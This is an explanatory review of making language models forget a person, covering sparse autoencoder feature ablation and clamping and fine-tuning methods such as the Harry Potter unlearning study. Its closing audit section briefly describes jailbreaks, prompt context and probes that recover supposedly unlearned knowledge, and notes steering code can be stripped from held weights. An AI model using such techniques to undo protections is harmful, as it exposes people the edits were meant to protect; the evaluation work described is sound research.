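# Making a language model forget a person by ablating or clamping sparse autoencoder features

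## What it means to ablate or clamp a feature

Machine unlearning means trying to remove particular knowledge from a trained AI model, such as dangerous, private or outdated information, without retraining the model from the start. One use is to make a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, forget a person. The model should then be unable to supply facts about that person but keep the rest of what it learned. The usual method is fine-tuning, or further training on chosen text, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training. A newer method changes the model's internal activity. Researchers train a second, much smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to split that activity into thousands of components called features. They look for the features that respond to the person, then switch them off or push them below zero. Most experiments of this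 kind have used Harry Potter or invented authors as the person to forget, and several of the techniques come from work on removing knowledge of hazardous biology.

Ablating or clamping a feature is attractive because someone can inspect the edit. *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) criticizes fine-tuning as opaque, which makes it hard to tell whether knowledge has been removed or only hidden. But *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) counts unlearning among the tasks on which SAEs have done poorly. It argues that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, whereas in these tasks the researcher knows the concept in advance and wants to act on it. Making a model forget a named person is a task of this kind.

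### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers and carries a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Later layers receive the output of earlier ones only through this stream, so *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a bottleneck. If the early layers have retrieved facts about Harry Potter after reading the name, the residual stream contains those facts, mixed with grammar, topic, tone and other information.

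*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out the working assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. No single number in the vector stands for the wizard. The paper also assumes that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. An SAE attempts to recover those directions.

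It has two parts. Write h for the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder turns h into a much longer list of activations z, one for each feature:

z = σ(Eh + b₁)

Here E is a learned matrix, b₁ a learned list of offsets, and σ a function that sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. Versions of σ differ. ReLU zeroes only negative values, JumpReLU zeroes everything under a threshold learned separately for each feature, and TopK keeps the K largest values and zeroes the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

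ĥ = b₂ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the model's state when it fires, and M is the number of features in the dictionary. In the smallest dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, M is 16,384, about seven times the number of dimensions in h.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make a loss as small as possible. In Gemma Scope's form it is

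L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of nonzero entries in z)

The first term penalises a poor copy and the second penalises the use of many features at once, with λ setting their relative weight. Templeton and colleagues penalised the size of the activations instead of the number of active features. The training objective doesn't specify which concepts the SAE should find. When features that people can understand emerge, they do so because a given token usually involves few concepts, and a dictionary of recognisable concepts can describe it compactly.

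Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and found features for famous people, countries and cities. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. The dictionaries' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's original vectors, leaving up to 35 percent unexplained.

### Zeroing, subtracting and clamping

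Suppose one feature responds to the person, with activation z and direction d at some token. Its contribution to the model's state is zd. To make the state look as if the activation had been some other value c, take away zd and put in cd:

h′ = h + (c − z)d

Every intervention here consists of a value for c and a rule for when to apply it. When an intervention edits several features, the total change is the sum of the individual changes.

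*Zeroing*, or zero ablation, sets c = 0, so h′ = h − zd. If z = 8, zeroing subtracts 8d. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses this form, subtracting each selected feature's activation times its direction and then running the rest of the model on the altered vector.

*Scaled subtraction* subtracts more than the feature contributed: h′ = h − αzd, with α greater than 1. If z = 8 and α = 3, it subtracts 24d, which has the same effect as setting the activation to −16. Farrell and colleagues tried an equivalent method, multiplying the activation by a negative constant.

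*Negative clamping* sets c to a fixed negative number whenever the feature fires. Farrell and colleagues mainly used this method, and found that zeroing did not work on their biology questions. With z = 8 and c = −20, the edit subtracts 28d.

*Conditional clamping* adds a test on the input. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) compute the share of tokens in a text on which at least one selected feature fires. They clamp only if this share exceeds its 95th percentile on ordinary text, so about one ordinary text in twenty will still trigger the clamp. When the clamp is triggered, it applies to every selected feature at every token, including tokens where the feature was inactive. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) use "conditional" for a different rule, in which activity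 in any selected feature triggers a clamp on one separate feature whose label concerns refusal.

The edits differ most where the feature fires weakly or not at all. The table shows how much each edit subtracts at a single token when α = 3 and c = −20, assuming the conditional rule of Muhamed and colleagues has been triggered.

| Activation z | Zeroing | Scaled subtraction | Negative clamping | Conditional clamping |
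|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8d | 24d | 28d | 28d |
| 0.5 | 0.5d | 1.5d | 20.5d | 20.5d |
| 0 | nothing | nothing | nothing | 20d |

Zeroing and scaled subtraction act in proportion to the feature's activation. Negative clamping makes nearly the same change whenever the feature is active, so a faint, possibly accidental response to a passing mention triggers almost as large an intervention as a strong response to the person's full name. False positives are therefore more harmful with clamping, which is the main argument for running a test to decide when to clamp.

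Gemma Scope's directions all have length 1, so the number in front of d in the formula is also the distance the vector moves. Lieberum and colleagues report that the typical size of the vectors can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so a clamp of −20 may be a drastic change at one layer or site and trivial at another.

Clamping several features at once can also move the vector further when their directions are similar. Ten pushes of 20 at right angles to each other shift it by about 63, but related features tend to point in similar directions. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) reports cosine similarities (1 for identical directions, 0 for a right angle) of at least 0.28 in a cluster of 36 features concerning wars, pandemics and other disasters. At a similarity of 0.28, the same ten pushes shift the vector by about 119. Ten features that all concern one person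 could well behave like this.

The encoder can never produce a negative activation, and some software doesn't allow one. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes a steering method that passes the altered activations through ReLU before decoding. With this method, an experimenter who believes they are clamping a feature to −20 is actually setting it to 0.

### Editing the vector or replacing it with a copy

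The formula above changes h directly. Many people instead picture ablating an SAE feature as encoding h, changing the feature's activation, decoding, and passing the result to the next layer. That procedure introduces an error unrelated to the person.

Let e be the reconstruction error, the part of the vector that the SAE fails to copy:

h = ĥ + e

Changing one activation from z to c changes the copy by (c − z)d. If the experimenter passes on the edited copy, the next layer receives

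ĥ + (c − z)d = h + (c − z)d − e

This gives the same result as editing the original, except that e is missing. It is missing at every token, whether or not the feature fires. A feature for one person might be active on a handful of tokens in a million, so on nearly all text the missing e is the only change.

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, write out both versions and add the error back in their experiments. *The Anatomy of Alignment* does the same, and describes this as the convention in SAE-Lens, a widely used software library. The two procedures are identical when the error is added back.

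He and colleagues measured the damage from the missing error by replacing the residual stream after layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE's copy and ablating nothing. The model's loss in predicting text rose by 0.162. In the usual logarithmic units, this means the probability given to the correct next token fell by about 15 percent on average. For the version of the model tuned to follow instructions, tested on chat data, the loss rose by 0.090, which means the probability fell by about 9 percent. Lieberum and colleagues found that copying errors in the residual stream hurt more than errors in the output of a single component, as one would expect of a bottleneck. However, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, responded to SAE copies almost as it did to genuine vectors, with only a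 small systematic shift. The damage evidently depends on the model, the layer and the dictionary, so it has to be measured each time.

When an experiment passes on the edited copy, the fair comparison is therefore with the model that has the SAE in place and nothing ablated. Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions about a person correctly, 70 percent with the SAE inserted, and 60 percent with the person's features zeroed as well. Compared with the untouched model, the ablation seems to have removed 20 points of knowledge, but 10 of those points are copying error, which will have lowered the model's accuracy on every other subject too. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an image classifier, made this comparison and found that suppressing single features slightly lowered the evidence for the right answer but changed no predictions.

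When the reconstruction error is added back, an edit with c = z returns h exactly, so the unmodified model is the right baseline. O'Brien and colleagues used this baseline and found that clamping can still do harm with the error restored. When they clamped one refusal feature upwards, to 12, in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.8 to 36.0 percent.

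However, the error e contains anything about the person that the SAE failed to capture, and adding e back passes that information unchanged to the later layers. Dropping e might make the model forget the person more thoroughly, but it would also discard everything else the SAE missed, none of which is labelled.

A second control tests whether any disturbance of similar extent would have had the same effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* compares its chosen features with an equal number picked at random. An experiment on forgetting a person needs this control too, because a broadly damaged model will also fail questions about Harry Potter.

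### Finding the features of a person

Features come out of training as numbered entries with no names. The quickest way to find one is to search by label on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dictionaries of features. Language models write the labels. Typically, researchers give a model the passages that activate a feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. He et al. did this with 20 passages per feature, checked some by hand, and found that about 10 percent of features had no discernible meaning. Even when a label looks right, the strongest passages can be misleading, because a feature that activates most on "Potter" may also activate, less strongly, on wizards in general. O'Brien et al., citing earlier work, warn that a label may correctly describe the text that activates a feature but fail to predict what happens when someone changes that feature.

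A more systematic method compares two sets of text, a forget set about the target and a retain set of material the model should keep. Farrell and colleagues count how often each feature fires on both sets, discard any that fire too often on the retain set (for example, on more than 1 percent of tokens), and rank the rest by how often they fire on the forget set. Muhamed and colleagues use squared activations instead of counts, which gives strong activations more weight, and consider only features whose ratio of forget to retain scores is in the top 5 percent. *CRISP* (2025) also starts by selecting features that are more active on a target set than on a retain set.

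All of these measure selectivity, meaning how much more strongly a feature fires on the target than on the text in the retain set. If the retain set is general encyclopaedia text, a feature for English boarding schools or for fantasy novels would look highly selective for Harry Potter. Adding other fantasy novels to the retain set would show that the fantasy feature is not specific to Harry Potter. For a real person, the retain set should include text about colleagues, rivals and others in the same field.

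The remaining approach is to examine a feature's output. Multiplying d by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into word predictions gives each token in the vocabulary a score. The highest scores show which tokens the feature promotes, and Neuronpedia lists these tokens. A feature that pushes the model towards "Hermione" and "Hogwarts" is a better candidate than one that only fires on those words. The calculation skips the layers between the feature and the output, so it is most informative for features late in the model.

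Only an intervention can show whether the model relies on a feature to recall facts. O'Brien and colleagues collected the features active in a single refusal, of which there were fewer than a hundred, then clamped candidates to see which ones changed the model's behaviour. People pose a further difficulty, because one person may be represented by several narrow features or have no feature of their own.

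Few researchers train their own dictionaries, because doing so takes a lot of computing power. Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Its main release has over 400 SAEs, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and some layers of the 27B model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million features. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes versions for the instruction-tuned models. Llama Scope offers 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each.

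He et al. found a feature specific to Brexit in a dictionary of 128,000 features, but the closest match in the smaller dictionary was a general feature for historical movements. Similarly, a moderately famous person may have their own feature only in a large dictionary.

### What would count as success

Muhamed and colleagues say that, ideally, a model after unlearning should be indistinguishable from one trained on everything except the forget set. Training that second model for each request is impractical, so researchers instead test four separate things.

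The facts about the target must be gone from the model. Because a model can guess correctly on multiple-choice questions, Farrell and colleagues use only questions that the original model answers correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options. They estimate that a model that has lost the facts should answer correctly under at most 6 of them. They also distinguish a model that has started guessing from one that consistently gives the same wrong answer. The second may have replaced one belief with another, so if the target is a real person, it could produce confident falsehoods about them.

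A model that has forgotten Albert Einstein should still know about Niels Bohr and the theory of relativity. Broad tests of side effects barely measure whether such related knowledge survives. Farrell and colleagues tested for side effects on history, geography, computer science and human ageing, all some distance from the biology they were removing. They claim that intervening on single features does minimal damage, but explicitly only in domains other than biology. Similar tests for a person would miss damage to the model's knowledge of that person's family, colleagues and field.

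The model must also keep its general ability. Researchers check this criterion most regularly, often by requiring a minimum score before they count a result. *AbsTopK* (2025) uses an unlearning test whose score is the most forgetting that negative clamping achieves while accuracy on MMLU stays above 0.99. A fixed minimum makes methods comparable, but it doesn't measure fluency or ability in subjects outside the test.

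The last requirement is that the knowledge should not come back. In a relearning test, the experimenter fine-tunes the altered model on related text that leaves out the answers. If the model then produces the missing facts, it must have kept them, since the new text did not supply them. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) argues that tests of output alone do not distinguish a deleted feature from a suppressed one.

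Zeroing or clamping a feature while the model runs doesn't change the weights. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the weights still contain the original knowledge, and Khoriaty and colleagues note that anyone who holds the weights can trivially remove the steering code. Doing so requires no retraining. These edits can therefore protect a person only while the operator keeps the weights private and applies the edits to every query.

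## How one person is spread over many features: Albert Einstein

One SAE dictionary for GPT-2 Small contains a feature for Albert Einstein. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) decomposed that feature's direction into broader concepts, including science, Germany and fame. The model also uses those concepts to represent other people. Depending on the dictionary, they may be combined in a single Einstein feature or spread over several general features that activate together. This largely determines how much of the model's knowledge of Einstein an ablation removes and which other people it affects.

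### The parts of the Einstein feature

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first. Instead of the language model's vectors, this second one, which they call a meta-SAE, takes in the decoder directions of the first, one per feature. The first SAE had 49,152 features, so the second had 49,152 directions to learn from. It had to rebuild each of them from a much smaller dictionary of 2,304 directions, using about four at a time:

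d_Einstein ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here b is a learned offset, each m is a direction in the second dictionary, and each w is its weight. The Einstein feature split into six parts: science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The last part reflects only the spelling of his name. A feature for rugby likewise contained sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

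GPT-4o-mini, a language model, wrote the descriptions of the parts. To check them, the researchers showed it the descriptions of one feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. Across the whole dictionary, the rebuilt directions explain only 55 percent of the variance in the originals. In Einstein's case, what the decomposition misses may include whatever distinguishes him from other famous German scientists, which is what an experimenter would most want to remove.

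The parts also closely resemble the features of an ordinary small dictionary, which has 3,072 features and was trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A small dictionary therefore tends to describe Einstein with several general features, while a large one can use a single feature that combines them. Leask and colleagues explain the difference with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need only six features, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine features, one for each combination, it activates only one. Because training penalises active features, it favours the nine when the SAE is large enough to hold them.

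### How splitting and absorption let part of a person escape

*Feature splitting* happens when one feature breaks into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues first described it in 2023. They found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded characters.

The same could happen to a person. Suppose a small dictionary has one Einstein feature and a larger one has three: one for Einstein the physicist, one for Einstein the refugee and public figure, and one for "Einstein" as a word for a clever person. If these three fire on 60, 30 and 10 percent of mentions of the name, zeroing only the first leaves 40 percent of the mentions untouched. A forget set made up only of passages from physics textbooks would reveal only the first feature.

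Split features are easy to recognise once someone looks for them. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant that is harder to notice, called *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one has taken over its role. Absorption follows from the training loss, as a simple case shows.

Suppose an SAE has a general feature for physicists, with direction p, and a narrow one for Einstein, with direction q. Einstein is always a physicist, so the model's vector at his name contains p + q. The SAE can copy this by firing both features, which adds 2λ to the loss, where λ is the penalty for each active feature. It can also change the narrow feature's direction to p + q and fire only that feature at Einstein's name, which adds λ. Both copies are equally accurate, so training favours the second option. The general feature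 ends up standing for all physicists except Einstein.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from four known features. When the four fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. But when one fired only if another did, the SAE's latent for the more general feature stayed off whenever the narrower feature fired, and the latent for the narrower feature mixed in the general feature's direction.

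They then found a real case in a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma 2 2B. One feature fires on most words that begin with S, but on "short" a feature for that specific word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Zeroing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. Zeroing it had no significant effect once the researchers had removed its "starts with S" component.

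The same happens with names. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on "she", "girl" and female names, including Lily. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature.

If the Einstein feature has absorbed the physicist direction, zeroing that one feature conveniently removes both. Absorption makes removal harder when Einstein is the general concept. A narrower feature for "Einstein's field equations" could absorb the Einstein direction, leaving the main Einstein feature inactive on that phrase, so neither zeroing nor negative clamping would change anything there. Selectivity scores don't reliably catch this, because they hardly drop when the feature is inactive on a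 few of a person's many mentions.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure is probably an underestimate, because it counts a case only when the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to other tokens. The same limit would apply to a person, since an edit at Einstein's name is too late to remove facts the model has already copied from there to later words.

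### When several people share a feature

The opposite failure occurs when an ablated feature also helps represent people whom the model should remember. A feature that fires on the word "Harry", for example, would be active for both Harry Potter and Prince Harry. The most direct evidence comes from image generators. In *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier SAE method degraded pictures of flowers in a cartoon style when it removed dogs in the same style. They identify features shared between related concepts as a key cause. Their own method brought the largest gains where the target and the retained concepts were most alike.

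A toy example with invented numbers shows how the damage adds up. Suppose a dictionary has five features relevant to Einstein, Max Planck and Marie Curie, and the features fire at these strengths when each name appears.

| Feature | Einstein | Planck | Curie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Physicist | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Germany | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Fame | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Radioactivity | 0 | 0 | 6 |
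| Total | 16 | 12 | 14 |

In this dictionary, Planck has no feature of his own, and the model seems to recognise him by a combination of general ones. The next table gives the share of each scientist's total removed by zeroing different features wherever they fire.

| Features zeroed | Einstein loses | Planck loses | Curie loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Einstein and Germany | 44% | 33% | 0% |
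| Einstein, physicist, Germany and fame | 100% | 100% | 57% |

The clean edit leaves three quarters of Einstein's signal in place. The thorough edit removes all of Planck's signal and more than half of Curie's, though neither was a target. Clamping the same four features to −5 whenever they fire does more damage, subtracting a total of 27 from Planck's activations, more than twice their original total, and 18 from Curie's.

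These percentages measure activation, and the model's knowledge may not fall in proportion. The model might still recall Einstein's birthplace from the 75 percent of activation that remains, or forget it after losing only the Germany feature. The toy case also leaves out reconstruction error, which could contain the detail that distinguishes Planck from other German physicists. It does support including colleagues in the retain set, because once Planck and Curie are there, only the first of Einstein's four features looks selective.

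A larger dictionary might replace the four features with one that fires only on Einstein and whose direction contains all four parts. Zeroing it would remove his entire signal and leave the signals for Planck and Curie unchanged. The mixture that Leask and colleagues found in the Einstein feature is therefore an advantage for forgetting him, provided that the feature fires on every mention of him and on nobody else. If it fires faintly on Planck, a negative clamp will push Planck's vector away from physics, Germany and fame.

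### Which people get a feature of their own

Templeton and colleagues found that the less often a concept occurs in text, the larger a dictionary generally has to be to contain a feature for it. Their three dictionaries had about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which roughly 2, 35 and 65 percent, respectively, were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. That left about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features, so the largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live features. Some of the features counted as dead may represent very rare things, since a feature for a person whose name appears once in 50 million tokens would probably not fire in that sample.

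As a rule of thumb in these dictionaries, a concept has about an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency is roughly one over the number of live features, or about one in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. A model can know things that occur less often than that. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 percent of them.

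Public dictionaries are far smaller. If the same rule held for Gemma Scope's 16,384-feature dictionaries, a person would have to be mentioned about once every 16,000 tokens to have their own feature, and hardly anyone is mentioned that often in ordinary text. This is only a rough guide, because the rule comes from a single model and much larger dictionaries, but it suggests that most people will appear in such a dictionary as combinations of general features.

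A feature for a private individual would require a much larger SAE. Suppose a name occurs 100 times in a trillion tokens of the language model's training text, or once in ten billion. By the same rule, the SAE would need about ten billion live features to have one for this person, some 850 times as many as Templeton and colleagues obtained. The SAE's own training text is another limit. Bussmann and colleagues used 500 million tokens, which would contain this name 0.05 times on average. The SAE would therefore most likely be trained on no text that mentions the person, even though the language model was trained on 100 mentions.

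The model's knowledge of the person would then lie partly in features for a first name, a town or an occupation, and partly in the reconstruction error. Leask and colleagues observed, on a small scale, that a missing feature adds to this error. A GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and a dictionary half its size had nothing similar. Wherever the phrase occurred, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, against 0.29 for the larger one. The pattern held on average across 657 features that the smaller dictionary lacked. A sharp rise in error at someone's name could therefore be a sign that the dictionary has no feature for them.

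Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a mathematical reason why common concepts come first. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. Under further conditions on the data and the training, they prove that a dictionary of size m recovers a basic feature if

p ≥ C × T(m)

where p is the share of texts in which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features rarer than the m-th most common, and C is a constant. If frequency falls with the square of a feature's rank, the number of features that the theorem guarantees grows with the square root of m. Four times the dictionary would then secure only twice as many features. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the guarantee, but rare people are still at the end of the queue.

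### Larger and nested dictionaries

A larger dictionary is the obvious remedy for a missing person, but it also gives an SAE more room to split and absorb. Bussmann and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off with a *Matryoshka* SAE, named after the nested Russian dolls. It consists of several dictionaries, each contained in the next. In their main experiment, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The training loss adds up the copying errors of all five:

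L = ‖h − ĥ₁‖² + ‖h − ĥ₂‖² + … + ‖h − ĥ₅‖²

Each ĥ is a copy made with only one dictionary's features. The loss also has a small extra term, omitted here. The smallest dictionary, made up of the first 2,048 features, must produce a fair copy of every vector on its own. If the general feature for physicists did not fire on Einstein because a later, narrower feature covered him, the smallest dictionary's copy of his vector would be less accurate. The early features therefore tend to stay general, and the later ones add detail.

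Bussmann and colleagues compared their design with a standard one on the first-letter test from Chanin and colleagues, with about 40 active features per token in each design.

| | Nested dictionary | Standard dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50 percent longer. The nested dictionaries also did considerably better on a test that resembles unlearning. The experimenter ablates the features of one class of text and checks whether a classifier for that class fails while classifiers for other classes keep working. But the classes were broad, and none was an individual person.

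Cleaner features would change what an ablation removes about a person. In the children's-story model, the nested dictionary kept a feature for female names alongside separate ones for Lily and Sue. In an equivalent dictionary for scientists, the physicist feature would stay active at Einstein's name, and his own feature would encode only what is distinctive about him. Zeroing his feature would leave Planck and Curie unaffected, but the model would still represent Einstein as a famous German physicist, as in the first row of the toy case. An experimenter could instead use his feature as a trigger and zero the general features only at tokens where it fires. In the toy case, this removes all of Einstein's signal and none of the others', but the method can't work for a person who has no feature of their own.

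Kim and colleagues change the training in another way. They label each image by concept and add a loss term that makes activation patterns more similar within a concept and more different between concepts. They report results for styles and objects in images. Applying the method to a person would require labelled text about that person and similar people before training the dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic about simply training larger dictionaries. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in every larger one. General features that disappeared at intermediate sizes sometimes returned at the largest. A feature for words beginning with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered.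 The dip vanished when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on how many features can be active. The largest dictionary had a feature at each level from music to jazz to John Coltrane. These results are encouraging for finding features for famous people, but the researchers did not test token-by-token activity in a model that writes text, or the removal of knowledge.

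### Whether a second dictionary would find the same person

All of this assumes that the Einstein feature reflects the language model rather than an accident of SAE training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how much SAE features depend on such accidents. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values, and matched each feature in one SAE with its best counterpart in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same counterpart, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

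In Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42 percent of 32,768 features were shared between training runs, compared with 30 percent of about 131,000 in Llama 3 8B. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run. Many of these had clear meanings, so they were not just noise. Overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and the features found in only one run were the ones that fired least often. Features for individual people are rare and need large dictionaries, so both findings suggest they are less likely to recur across runs. Older ReLU SAEs shared more features across runs than TopK SAEs did.

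Nesting doesn't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). More training data makes features more reproducible, but slowly. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2 percent of features strictly matched the reference with 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did with 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at these smaller amounts, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are reproducible. Of all their tests, scores for unlearning a subject varied most with the SAE's type and settings.

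The disagreement may be less serious than it looks. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the unstable features contribute little to the autoencoder's copy of the model's activity and cluster in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. Two dictionaries might therefore divide the same region of that activity into different features. Removing every feature in the region could have a similar effect with either dictionary, whereas removing a single feature might not. An experimenter testing this on a named person would have to repeat the ablation with several dictionaries, finding the person's features anew in each, because a result from one dictionary could depend on the random values its training started from.

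## Forgetting by fine-tuning: Harry Potter and 200 real people

Fine-tuning doesn't use a dictionary of features, so it can be used even when the person has no feature of their own. The hard part is deciding what the model should predict once the facts are gone. Researchers have worked on this since 2023, first with Harry Potter and then with real people, and their results are the standard an SAE method has to meet.

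### How Llama 2 lost Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books. They found this unpromising because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word makes the model worse at handling the phrase "my name is". And if the model gives nearly all its probability to "Ron" and "Hermione" when naming Harry's best friends, penalising "Ron" mostly shifts probability to "Hermione".

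Training therefore needs a substitute for every word, namely what a model that had never seen the books would have predicted. Eldan and Russinovich estimated these substitutes in two ways and combined the results.

They first trained a copy of the model further on the books and on synthetic discussions of them, 3.1 million tokens in all. This *reinforced model* brings up Harry Potter with little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt suggests the books. If the reinforced model gives a word a higher score than the original model does, the word is probably tied to the books.

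For the second estimate, they had GPT-4 pick out about 1,500 distinctive expressions and propose a generic equivalent for each. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Ron" became "Tom". They substituted these into the text and gave it to the original model, which tends to predict ordinary continuations for a boy called Jon at the Mystic Academy.

Let t be the score that the original model gives a word after reading the translated text, and r the score that the reinforced model gives it after reading the real text. The combined score is

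s = t − α × max(0, r − t)

with α = 5. To take invented numbers, suppose that after "Harry's best friends are", "Ron" has t = 4 and r = 12, while "Sarah" has t = 3 and r = 2. "Ron" then scores 4 − 5 × 8 = −36, and "Sarah" keeps its 3. The highest-scoring word becomes the label for that position. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the real text with these labels as the correct answers, for about 150 steps.

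When a name recurred, the model could learn from the labels to write inconsistent sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". To address this, Eldan and Russinovich left a distinctive term out of the loss after its first appearance in a passage and lowered the scores of equivalents whose originals had already appeared.

The first measure was a *familiarity* score, for which GPT-4 sorted the model's completions of 300 prompts into four categories. Only two categories counted toward the score. Completions that revealed names or details unique to the books had a weight of five, and those that mentioned wizards or fantasy unprompted had a weight of one. Fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.290 to 0.007. It also lowered a second score, the average probability of book-specific words after 30 prompts, from 0.244 to 0.006.

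Accuracy on seven standard benchmarks fell by between 0.6 and 2.6 percentage points. The largest drop, from 44.0 to 41.4 percent, was on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Using the generic equivalents without the reinforced model could bring familiarity just as low, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge then fell to about 40 percent. The paper's abstract reports about one GPU-hour of fine-tuning, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training of Llama 2. The main text gives 30 minutes on four chips, which would be two GPU-hours.

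When asked who Harry Potter was, the altered model said he was a British actor, writer and director. The method relies on the books' unusual vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich warn that non-fiction has fewer distinctive terms, and a real person's biography is mostly ordinary towns, dates and job titles.

### What audits of the model recovered

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to attack it. Within months, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) did so in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The unlearning held up fairly well on familiarity. The altered model scored 77 percent below the original, a smaller drop than the 98 percent in the first paper, and it also scored lower in Spanish and Russian. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, raised its score modestly. Including the opening lines of the first book or a summary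 in the prompt also raised it.

Other measures showed much less forgetting. A high familiarity score requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid, so Lynch and colleagues tried trivia questions instead. The altered model did better than the original on short answers and almost as well on questions with two options. Lynch and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's internal activations. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the altered model as on the original, so the facts were evidently still available inside the altered model.

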